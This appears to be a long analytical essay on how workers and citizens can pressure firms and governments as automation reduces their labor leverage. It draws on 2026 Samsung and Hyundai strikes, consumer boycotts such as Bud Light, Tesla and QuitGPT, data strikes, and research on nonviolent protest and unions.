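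*A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Samsung prepared for the strike by feeding fewer wafers into its lines, because a stoppage halfway through the process could ruin wafers worth $20,000 each. Samsung would have had little reason to do this if it had been confident that its machines would keep running without the strikers. The two sides reached a deal on the eve of the strike, so nobody found out whether they would.

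Samsung made large concessions. UPI's *Samsung Electronics averts strike with new wage deal* listed an average raise of 6.2%, an end to the rule that capped bonuses at half of annual salary, and a special bonus for chip workers of up to 10.5% of their division's operating profit. The union had asked for 15%. Samsung would pay the special bonus only if the company met performance targets, and in shares that workers could not sell immediately. On May 27, 74% of the 62,616 workers who voted approved the agreement, according to Reuters' *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026).

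Lost output alone does not easily explain the size of the concession. An analyst at the bank JPMorgan, whom Gioino cites, estimated that the strike would cost more than 4 trillion won in revenue, and that meeting the union's demands in full would cut the year's operating profit by 7% to 12%. Forecasters expected Samsung and its Korean rival SK Hynix to earn about 500 trillion won together. If Samsung earned half of that, even a 7% cut would cost it 17.5 trillion won, more than four times the revenue lost to the strike.

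Other estimates of the possible damage were much higher. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval* put direct and indirect losses at 10 trillion to 100 trillion won, a range too wide to settle the matter. Samsung also had to worry about losing staff to SK Hynix, which had promised its workers 10% of operating profit for ten years with no cap. The union's chairman said about 200 Samsung employees had moved there in four months. Being able to leave for a competitor gave workers marketplace power, which would have put pressure on Samsung even if every memory line could keep running during a strike.

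The government was a third source of pressure. Chips make up about 35% of South Korea's exports, and a cabinet minister took part in the talks. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) called his or her participation highly unusual for a dispute at a single company. The government could also have used emergency powers to halt a strike, so its involvement did not help only the workers.

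The deal then split the workforce. Memory workers could expect bonuses averaging about 567 million won ($367,000) for the year, while employees who made phones, televisions and appliances received shares worth about 6 million won ($3,900). In the union that led the talks, where chip workers dominate, 80.6% voted yes, compared with 21.1% in a second union that draws more on the other divisions. About 18,000 people left the leading union within days of the signing, and it lost its legal status as the majority union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

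The gap exists partly because Samsung was making far more profit from memory than from phones. But it also shows how workers in a strong position can win a large settlement that leaves their colleagues with very little. A union of phone and appliance workers asked a court to suspend the agreement and lost. In August it took a complaint to the regional labor commission, which could lead to changes or new talks (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*).

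Workers at a bottleneck may also lose the legal right to strike. Samsung Biologics, a sister company that makes drugs under contract, lost roughly 150 billion won in sales during a five-day strike in May 2026. A court had already barred strikes in three of its production processes, including filling bulk containers. In October an appeal court extended the ban to all nine processes that management had listed, including growing cells and filtering out viruses. Kim (2026), in *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*, judged that the ruling in effect blocked a three-week strike planned for later that month. The union said that it would appeal and that other collective action remained legal. If courts elsewhere follow this reasoning, automation could give a few workers great potential leverage but no lawful way to use it.

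### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

Workers at the carmaker Hyundai Motor went on strike partly over robots that might replace them. In January 2026 its parent group announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on production lines. Atlas is due to start work at a plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and spread to other factories later. The Korean union vowed to keep the robots off the lines unless it agreed to them, and added a demand for guaranteed employment and working conditions to that year's wage talks. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike in June.

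Hyundai Motor's workers could still stop production. Each of them struck for 60 hours in July and August, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Because the plants run two shifts, this disrupted 120 hours of production. According to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), industry sources estimated the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

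Hyundai and its union reached a deal on August 25, and 61.55% of those voting approved it on August 31, as 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reported. Workers received a raise of 100,000 won (about $72) a month, a bonus of four times their monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 company shares. The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won in total. Hyundai also dropped ten damages claims worth 21.17 billion won against the union, according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026).

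The union won much less on robots. It accepted that Hyundai needs robotics and AI to stay competitive, and the company promised to share information about new technology and work with employees on how to respond to it. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reported that on AI the two sides agreed only to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. The union got no veto over the robots and no guarantee of jobs. Hyundai did agree to hire 500 production workers in South Korea by the end of 2028, about one for every 80 union members. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) presents the hiring as a response to fears of job losses.

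A likely reason for the difference is that the bonus has a known price, while a job guarantee could reduce Hyundai's expected savings from robots substantially for decades. Also, the first robots will work in Georgia, where a strike in South Korea can't stop them. The members were losing wages every week over a danger at least two years away. They can raise the subject again while Hyundai's Korean plants still need them, but each robot that can do an assembler's job will make the next strike less costly for the company.

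### What strikers can do when output continues

A strike that does not stop production still gives workers time, public attention and a reason to talk about their employer. OCAW used all three against Shell in 1973, seven years before the strike at Deer Park. The union wanted more say over health and safety, and its leaders knew they could not beat Shell alone. They argued that a company that did not care about poisoning its workers would not care about polluting other people's air and water.

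The argument won them unusual allies. A week after the strike began, 11 large environmental organizations backed it and called for a national boycott of Shell. The Sierra Club, one of the more conservative groups, joined in March despite angry letters from members who did not consider the workplace an environmental issue. By April, Shell's US sales had fallen by 20% to 25%, according to *This Day in Labor History*, a series on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Some of that fall may have had other causes, but the boycott gave the union a way to threaten Shell's income without stopping the refineries.

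The union ran out of money before Shell gave in. It was paying large sums in strike benefits, many members wanted to go back to work, and a local branch in Texas defied the leadership and settled on its own. The strike ended on June 4. Even so, almost all of the union's later contracts had much stronger health and safety clauses, and several environmental groups committed to workplace health. Early describes such an outcome as fighting the oil industry to a draw. The company may have found safety clauses easier to accept than large raises, especially after the public heard about the hazards.

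In 1980 the union tried again to inform the public. At a forum at the University of Houston, its officials and a doctor it had hired warned about fires, toxic fumes and exhausted replacement crews. According to Shell's newsletter, almost everyone in the audience was a union supporter, though the event received some press coverage. Shell still printed a reply to each charge for its staff. The forum probably persuaded few people who did not already agree, and this time the union had no boycott to turn concern into lost sales.

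Strikers can also take what they know to investors, regulators and business customers. In October 2026 the union at Samsung Biologics asked South Korea's stock exchange and financial regulator to delay the company's sale of new shares, arguing that the labor dispute made its business uncertain. A brokerage that Kim cites noted that drug companies sign multiyear contracts with Samsung Biologics and consider its labor relations when choosing a supplier. A company that depends on a few large customers could lose business over a public dispute even if its production never stopped.

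Allies are most useful when they have leverage that the strikers lack. In August 1936, 35 newsroom workers walked out of William Hearst's *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. Hundreds of dockworkers, loggers and truck drivers joined their picket line. The drivers' union refused to deliver newsprint, and when Hearst tried to use a rival's presses, the workers there would not cross the picket line. The newspaper stayed shut for more than three months, until Hearst recognized the union. Driverless trucks and automated presses would have kept the newspaper running.

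The environmental groups of 1973 were less exposed to automation, because they asked people to stop buying gasoline and did not need anyone to stop working. But they relied on refinery workers to tell them what happened inside the plants. If a refinery has no operators, nobody there can go on strike, and its neighbors will have to learn about leaks and fires from instruments, inspectors or the company.

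## Consumer boycotts and the withdrawal of custom or data

A consumer boycott, such as the one against Shell in 1973, is an organized refusal to buy from a firm until it changes what it does. People who do not work for the firm can boycott it, but they need either money they would otherwise have spent there or an audience whose opinion the firm cares about.

### Lost sales and damaged reputation

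The sociologist Brayden King distinguishes two ways a boycott can hurt a company. It can deprive the company of sales and other resources, which King calls market disruption. It can also damage the company's image through newspapers and other third parties, which King calls mediated disruption. Mediated disruption can happen even if hardly anyone stops buying.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 US boycotts that began between 1990 and 2005 and appeared in at least one of five national newspapers. Religious grievances were the most common motive, followed by racial discrimination and the environment. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample leaves out campaigns that none of the five newspapers covered.

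Some of the demands cost little to meet. In 2001, civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to a Toyota advertisement showing a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget.

King used share prices to measure market disruption. On the day activists announced a boycott and the day after, the target's shares fell on average about half a percent below the level expected from the rest of the market's movement. The drop reflects what investors expected, which may differ from what customers did.

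Continued press coverage did more damage. Each earlier article about a boycott made the fall on the next day of coverage about 0.6 percentage points larger. An increase from average coverage to the heaviest in the sample brought a fall of 2.77%. Few boycotts received that much coverage, since the five newspapers printed on average fewer than one further article about each target in the six months after the announcement. Large organizations received more than ten times as much of this coverage as informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of admired firms also attracted far more coverage than unranked ones.

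*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. Media coverage may not fully explain the concessions, because journalists also prefer to write about campaigns that look likely to win.

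King said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, a 2017 Northwestern IPR article, that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and many boycotters, such as animal-rights activists who refuse to eat at KFC, were never its customers. King also wondered whether boycotts had become so frequent that companies could wait for the public to move on. McDonnell and King describe how targeted companies also protect their image by advertising their good works, without conceding anything to activists or addressing their complaint.

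### How far sales fall, and for how long

Researchers can now measure lost sales directly from shopping records. In July 2020 the head of Goya, a company that sells Latin American food, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organized a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the whole gain disappeared within three weeks. Latinos, Goya's core customers, did not buy significantly less.

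Fewer people could join the Goya boycott than the buycott opposing it. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) notes that only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products and could stop, while any shopper could start. The boycott still had a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks, according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* (2022).

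Buycotts, in which people buy more from a company because they support its stance, often outweigh boycotts. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used payment-card records covering about a fifth of US consumption to study 116 cases of companies taking controversial social stances. They inferred people's views partly from their donations to political groups and charities. In the month after a widely known stance, the customers most opposed cut their spending at the company by 12%, while those most in favor raised theirs by 19%. Both effects were weaker but still present a year later. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard of raised the company's revenue by 3% on average in the first month. However, companies tend to take stances that their own customers like, so this average is a poor guide to what happens when a company offends its customers.

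In April 2023 Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Bud Light, sent a personalized can of the beer to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. She showed it in a video, and conservatives called for a boycott. Bud Light's sales in the week to April 15 were 17% lower than a year before, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023). Jura Liaukonyte, one of the researchers who studied Goya, said at the time that interest in such boycotts had usually disappeared within two or three weeks.

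The 2023 Bud Light boycott was long-lasting. The economist Aljoscha Janssen followed 585 households that regularly bought the beer and found that they bought 34% to 37% less of it after the boycott began (Sex, Drugs and Economics, *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases*, 2026). Bud Light's share of beer sales in US stores fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in the summer of 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and it was still losing volume in 2026 (Everything PR News, *Has Bud Light Recovered?*, 2026). The boycott can't explain the whole decline, because sales had been falling since 2008.

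The dispute at Tesla was about the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared US counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Demand for Teslas had been growing faster in the more Democratic counties until Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after which the pattern reversed. The researchers estimate that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million US sales by April 2025, and would otherwise have sold 67% to 83% more cars.

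These figures depend on an estimate of how many Teslas Democrats would have bought if Musk had stayed out of politics. One method assumes the earlier trend would have continued, and the other uses sales of rival electric and hybrid cars as a comparison. The two methods gave similar answers, which makes the estimate more credible. Neither separates people who joined a boycott from people who simply no longer liked the brand.

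Tesla's US registrations fell by 10% in 2025, according to Electrek. Its worldwide sales then rose by 6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Click2Houston's *Tesla sales rise after brutal year of Musk boycotts* (2026). In the second quarter they were 25% higher than a year earlier, and the Associated Press's *Tesla sales rose last quarter* (2026) reported that Europeans angry with Musk had begun to buy again. Some of the damage, which had lasted for years, seems to have been reversible.

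### Why substitutes matter

People can keep up a boycott more easily when another company sells a similar product. Liaukonyte found that the Goya boycott worked best against products like beans, which other companies also sell, and less well against its adobo seasoning. A Bud Light drinker gives up very little by ordering another light beer. Other people can also see which car someone drives or which beer they order in a bar, but they rarely see which beans a family keeps at home.

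Substitutes also limit how much an industry loses. The households in Janssen's study bought about 160 fewer ounces of Bud Light a month and 70 to 90 more ounces of other beer. Some of that money could still go to Anheuser-Busch, which also makes Michelob Ultra, the beer that overtook Bud Light in volume in September 2025. Gillingham and colleagues found that buyers who turned away from Tesla switched almost one for one to other electric and hybrid cars.

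A boycott works best against a company that does something its competitors don't. Customers who object to one carmaker's robots can buy from another that still employs people. If nearly every carmaker uses robots, those customers have to pay more for a car made by people, buy a used one or go without.

Even a large loss does not guarantee a concession. Anheuser-Busch put two marketing executives on leave within weeks of the start of the Bud Light boycott. Its political action committee, which had split its donations almost evenly between the parties, favored Republicans in the 2024 election cycle, according to NOTUS's *How Bud Light Won Back MAGA*. The company may have been trying to win back conservatives, though it had other reasons to seek political allies. Tesla had less to offer boycotters, because its managers could not easily change their chief executive's politics.

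### Where boycotters get their money

Household spending makes up roughly two-thirds of US economic output, so firms as a group need customers. But a particular group of customers has leverage only over firms that earn a good part of their revenue from it. Conway and Boxell express this in a formula, which in words is:

Change in revenue = the sum, over all groups of customers, of (the group's share of sales × the share of the group that hears about the issue × the change in spending among those who hear)

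Suppose people who live on wages account for half of a store's sales, half of them hear about a boycott, and those who hear cut their spending there by 20%. The store loses 5% of its revenue (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). If automation reduces wages until the same people account for only a tenth of sales, the same boycott costs the store 1%. A boycott over lost jobs puts especially little financial pressure on a store because the people with the strongest reason to join have the least money to withdraw.

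If wages disappeared, people could spend only what they received from property or the state. Someone living on dividends could boycott a store as before. So could someone on a universal basic income, as long as the payment came in cash and the store had competitors. The store would lose the same sale whether the customer had earned the money or received it from the government.

However, the government would control how much people living on state payments had to spend. If it replaced cash with vouchers for chosen suppliers, recipients could no longer take their business elsewhere. If it cut payments, later boycotts would reduce companies' sales by less. Recipients would therefore need another form of influence, such as the vote, to protect their power as consumers.

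The owners of automated firms may have their own reasons to keep customers supplied with money. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models this possibility. It assumes increasing returns, meaning that the cost per unit falls as a firm makes more. If a production line costs $1 billion to set up, a million buyers must each cover $1,000 of that cost, but 100,000 buyers must each cover $10,000. The model also assumes that people buy a different mix of goods as they grow richer.

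In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces skilled workers and the middle class shrinks. Demand for mass-produced goods may then fall so far that the owners of the technology lose money too. These owners, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, hold political power and may support a basic income or other policies that keep people buying, but they disagree about how far to go. Producers of luxuries want a middle class, while producers of necessities tend to favor automation with minimal redistribution, probably because even poor people buy necessities but have nothing left over for luxuries.

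In the model, ordinary people could keep some purchasing power after machines took their jobs, but they would have little leverage because the owners choose the policy that suits their own profits. The owners would also face a collective action problem. Each would gain from customers having more money, but would prefer that other owners provide it. An owner whose customers are all companies would have even less reason to contribute.

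### Firms that sell to other firms or to governments

Consumers can't directly boycott a company they don't buy from. If a manufacturer sells machine tools to factories, consumers can hurt it only by boycotting the factories' products until the factories change suppliers. For this to work, consumers need to know which factories buy from the manufacturer, and those factories need another source of machine tools. Each further step between consumers and the target makes a boycott harder to organize.

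Boycotts can hurt government contractors in a different way, because politicians may avoid being seen with a company that the public dislikes. A study described in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* found that after boycotts, politicians returned a larger share of the targeted companies' campaign contributions. Congress also invited those companies to testify less often, and government agencies awarded them fewer contracts. A boycott can therefore cost a company public money even if the boycotters were never its customers. This pressure works only while politicians worry about how voters see them, and it is unlikely to work when the government wants the company to do what the boycotters oppose.

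Employees are another reason for a company to protect its reputation. King notes that a good image helps a company keep its staff, and Conway and Boxell found that the views of employees and customers were among the best predictors of which side a company took on a social issue, while the views of its board predicted little. A company that replaced its staff with machines would no longer have this reason to protect its reputation.

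### Campaigns to cancel AI subscriptions

In 2026, activists tried boycotting AI companies. The QuitGPT campaign began after public records showed that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. Organizers first reported about 17,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, a number that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify.

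The campaign grew quickly when OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense, after the department's standoff with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By early March the organizers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) explained that this number included people who had only shared boycott messages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported that after the deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT phone app at almost four times the previous rate, and downloads fell by 13%. ChatGPT was losing subscribers and market share, while Anthropic's Claude was gaining both.

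This fits the evidence on beer and cars, since Claude is a close substitute and people can switch in minutes. The number of deleted apps is a poor measure of lost revenue, because users of a free service pay nothing. If 1.5 million people had each canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month. The real loss was presumably smaller, and the company would have weighed it against the value of a long relationship with the government. The campaign's clearest result was to move some customers to a competitor rather than to change OpenAI's policy.

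The podcaster Scott Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten consumer technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that Galloway chose companies with "outsized influence" over the national economy and President Trump. Customers would hurt the companies, and the companies' executives would then press the president. For this to work, the companies would have to lose enough money for their executives to risk a quarrel with the government, and the president would have to need the executives' support.

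Avoiding ten large companies is also harder than avoiding one chatbot. Spotify's subscriber numbers kept growing despite calls in 2022 to boycott it over its contract with the podcaster Joe Rogan, according to Kellogg Insight. A subscription renews unless the customer cancels, so habit favors the company. But a customer who cancels does not have to repeat the decision every week, as someone avoiding a brand of beer does.

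### Withholding data

People with no money to spend can still withhold data. In a data strike, they delete their records or stop a company from collecting new ones, hoping to make its models worse. Unlike boycotters, they may keep using the service.

In 2019, the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and colleagues simulated data strikes against film recommendation systems. They removed some users' ratings from public datasets and measured how much worse the recommendations became. The simulations suggested that data strikes could be effective, but the results may not apply to large language models. Film recommendations depend directly on what similar viewers liked, whereas a language model learns from a far wider range of material.

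How much a data strike hurts a company depends on how much the missing data would have improved its model. Suppose the model's error falls by 5% each time the company doubles its data, and every user supplies the same amount. If half the users withdraw their data, the error rises by about 5%. If a random tenth withdraw, it rises by less than 1%, which would barely affect the company.

A much smaller group could do more damage if it supplied something rare. A few hundred speakers of a little-used language might provide nearly all the recordings a company could use to train a model on that language. They would resemble workers who do a bottleneck task, except that the company could keep using their recordings after they stopped cooperating. Unless the law forces the company to delete old data and retrain its models, a strike mainly affects what the company can learn in the future.

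Synthetic data, which companies generate with AI models, weakens data strikes further. It is most useful where a computer can check the answer. A company can have a model attempt a million programming problems, keep the solutions that pass the tests, and train the next model on them without help from users. Synthetic data is a poorer substitute for information only people can supply, such as which film they enjoyed or what they now want to buy.

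Companies value those records largely because they help sell things to people. If households have less to spend, information about their tastes is also worth less, so a data strike, like a consumer boycott, puts less pressure on companies. Firms that sell to other firms will care more about how factories, warehouses and software perform, which automated equipment can record without consumers' cooperation.

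## What mass protest achieves without a strike

People can join a mass protest without striking or breaking the law. Someone who joins a permitted march on a Sunday still goes to work on Monday, pays taxes and obeys the police. The march closes a few streets for an afternoon, but the government loses nothing it needs. A lawful march can therefore work only by informing officials, persuading other people, or making officials afraid of what the crowd might do next.

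In the 1990s the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled protest as a source of information for politicians, who do not know how many people care about an issue, or how much. Attending a protest takes time and is sometimes dangerous, so a large turnout is better evidence of strong feeling than a petition with the same number of names. If people no longer had jobs, more of them could attend, but officials might conclude less from each person's presence because the time would be easier to give.

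Even a failed protest can win concessions by making rulers fear another one. In *The Pillars of Protest*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen explain that a ruler who has seen people fill the streets knows they could do it again. He may then allow elections, because losing one is safer than facing a revolution. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 made elites in other countries fear a revolution at home, which led them to give urban workers shorter hours and larger social programs.

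Those workers could also strike, and some might have taken up arms, so marching alone did not cause the fear. A crowd frightens officials only if they can imagine it doing something worse later. People whose work nobody needed could not threaten a general strike, but they might still block roads, win over soldiers or vote the government out.

### The success rates of nonviolent campaigns

The best-known evidence on mass protest comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a national government, expel a foreign power or create an independent state. Nonviolent campaigns were almost twice as likely to succeed as violent ones.

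Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, used a larger set of 628 campaigns that ran to 2019. A campaign succeeded if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and because of its own efforts. The 565 campaigns that had ended turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

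Chenoweth attributes the difference mainly to the number of people who take part. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 1.6% of the country's population, compared with 0.4% for the average armed one. A march can draw older people, parents and others who would never join a guerrilla army. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include friends and relatives of the officials and soldiers whom the ruler relies on.

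Popular causes may attract large crowds and also be easier to win. Dahl and colleagues cite research showing that groups able to mobilize many people tend to choose nonviolent methods, while small groups, such as minor separatist movements, more often turn to violence. Separatist campaigns succeeded 9% of the time, and campaigns to change a regime 41%. Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns still did better after accounting for the regime's type, repression and military strength. This makes it less likely that nonviolent movements simply faced weaker governments, but it does not account for how popular each cause was before the campaign began.

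The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% from 2010 to 2019. Violent campaigns succeeded only 8% of the time in that decade. *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a Harvard Ash Center page about Chenoweth's research group, reports that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. That figure measures something different from the success rates, because a movement can remove a ruler without getting democracy. Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but after a coup in 2013 their country became slightly less democratic than it had been under him.

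Dahl and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis in which nonviolent mass mobilization clearly increased democracy only between 1980 and 2010, with no reliable effect before or after. The 51% average may therefore be a poor guide to the chances of a campaign that starts now.

Chenoweth thinks movements have changed more than the governments they face. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. More than half of nonviolent movements in the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Movements can use social media to fill a square within days, but the police can read their posts, and they often have no organization that can negotiate or keep people involved afterward. Movements also rely heavily on marches and neglect general strikes.

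This explanation is hard to separate from the rival one, that governments have become better at defeating protest. Chenoweth notes that governments infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, which frightens away other supporters. Such tactics would make movements both smaller and more violent. Either way, governments in the 2010s defeated most of these campaigns while still depending on human workers, soldiers and police.

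### How much of the success came from labor

Nonviolent campaigns also use strikes and boycotts, so their success rates do not measure what marches achieve alone. The governor of Puerto Rico resigned in 2019 after hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated and stopped work. In Sudan's revolution the same year, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the regime. Chenoweth argues that general strikes can win concessions sooner than demonstrations because they disrupt the economy. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than massive demonstrations do.

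People in Hong Kong used both mass protest and a strike within a year. In 2019 huge crowds protested against a bill that would have made it easier to send suspects to mainland China for trial. The government postponed the bill and, after months of clashes, withdrew it. In February 2020 hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with the mainland to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. The strikers were unusually hard to replace at the start of an epidemic, which helps explain their success. But the marchers also won their original demand, without anyone depending on their work. Protesters did not win their further demands, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law. By May 2022, the authorities had arrested more than 10,000 people for protest-related offenses.

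Two larger studies tested whether workers make a difference. For *Striking it Free?*, Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017) collected data on whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance campaigns. Union participation made short-term success more likely and failure less likely, and it improved the prospects for democracy afterward. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed quickly, but size had no reliable relationship with the risk of failure or with later democracy. Size can raise the chance of success without lowering the risk of failure because some campaigns end in between, for instance with partial concessions.

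*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examines which social group predominated in each movement against a regime from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed movements of industrial workers more often than it followed other movements or periods without organized mass opposition. This result held when the researchers accounted for other likely explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The relationship was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, by the same researchers, reports that peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

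Both studies are observational, so other factors could explain the link they found between labor's role and democracy. Unions may join a campaign once the ruler already looks weak, and countries that let unions organize may be easier to democratize anyway. But the studies found this link using different measures of labor's role, so some of the success of mass protest in the past century probably came from protesters who could also strike.

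### Whether unions matter for their output or their organization

Unions may help a movement because their members can stop production, an advantage they would lose once machines do the work. They may also help because they are good at organizing people, which another kind of organization might be able to do instead. Butcher and colleagues expect both leverage and organization to matter. In their theory, unions have leverage because the state partly depends on the networks of people that unions organize, and their local branches and national structure help a campaign survive setbacks.

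The record of peasant movements seems to support the explanation based on output. Subsistence farmers are numerous and poor, so they could gain a great deal from democracy, but they grow food mainly for themselves, so a regime loses little if they stop. But peasants also live far apart, which makes organizing harder, and only 25% of peasant-led movements used nonviolent tactics, compared with 69% of those dominated by industrial workers. Any of these differences could explain why peasants so rarely won.

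The contrast between Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 and 2012 suggests that organization matters. According to research cited by Dahl and colleagues, Tunisian unions kept up the pressure after the country's ruler fell by coordinating protests on successive days, in many places and across different sectors, which gave the transitional government little time to recover. Egyptian activists gathered large crowds after Friday prayers, but most people then went home, and the protests drew on a narrower range of groups. Tunisia became a democracy for some years. Its unions could also call strikes, so leverage over output may have mattered too, but the comparison shows that they also contributed coordination.

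Students are a cleaner comparison because they produce very little that a government needs. Research that Dahl and colleagues cite found that student movements were more likely than others to succeed, apparently because students more often choose nonviolent methods. Students live and study close together, so they can easily gather a crowd. Their success suggests that a group can be effective without controlling any output, although a student movement may still need workers to join before a regime falls.

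Unions can also negotiate. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* argues that talks between rulers and their opponents on a move to democracy succeed when trade unions take part or when the regime already tolerates some independent groups. A likely reason is that a union, unlike a leaderless crowd, can promise to end the protests and get its members to comply.

Researchers could better separate the effect of a union's organization from the effect of its power to halt production by comparing unions of similar size and structure whose members do very different work. If a union of museum staff helped a campaign as much as a union of power-plant operators, organization would be the likely explanation. Existing evidence suggests that organization matters in its own right, but it does not show how much unions would help if everyone knew they could no longer halt production.

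Automation may weaken the organizations too. An essay in Boston Review argues that unions sustained democracy in rich countries by uniting people around wages and living standards, which politicians could bargain over. Union membership in the US private sector fell from a peak of more than 35% to 6.2% in 2019, and according to the essay, no other organization has united people as effectively. Unions recruited people who already met every day and had the same employer. Organizers of people without jobs would have to meet them somewhere else, such as a church, a housing block or a sports club. Dahl and colleagues report that lasting civil society groups that do not seek power for themselves help countries democratize, so the replacements would not need to be unions, but someone would have to build them, preferably before the unions are gone.

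### Protest that changes votes

Protesters in a democracy can succeed without stopping production if they change how other people vote. This effect is hard to measure because a town with a large protest probably agreed with the protesters already. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) solved this problem by using rain, which reduces attendance at a protest whatever the town's politics.

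Researchers studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing income taxes. The researchers compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that had less, 2,758 in all. After they accounted for how often it rains in each place, whether it rained that day was effectively random. Rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008, but rain cut attendance roughly in half.

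In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Votes for Democrats hardly changed. The number of votes each additional protester brought in is therefore:

Additional Republican votes ÷ additional protesters = 1.04% of the population ÷ 0.082% of the population ≈ 12.7

The researchers' own estimate is 12.6, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Even at the low end, most of the additional votes would have come from people who had not been at the rallies.

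The protesters seem to have gained these votes through the groups they formed afterward. Many organizers first met at a rally. By the following summer, dry counties had about 13% more local organizers than rainy ones, and their rallies in April 2010 were about twice as large. In October 2010, an average of 12% of people strongly supported the Tea Party, and the share was almost 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones.

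Politicians changed their behavior before the election. In 2010, House members from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from rainy districts, out of 24 votes that a conservative group scored. Democratic members were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire if their district had been dry.

These findings are evidence against the idea that protests work mainly by informing politicians about public opinion. Rain changed the size of the crowd without changing what local people believed, so a politician who took a small crowd as a sign of weak support would have been misled only until polls and later events corrected the mistake. The effect of the rain should then have faded, but it didn't. Madestam and colleagues conclude that personal contact between activists and their neighbors explains much of the protests' effect.

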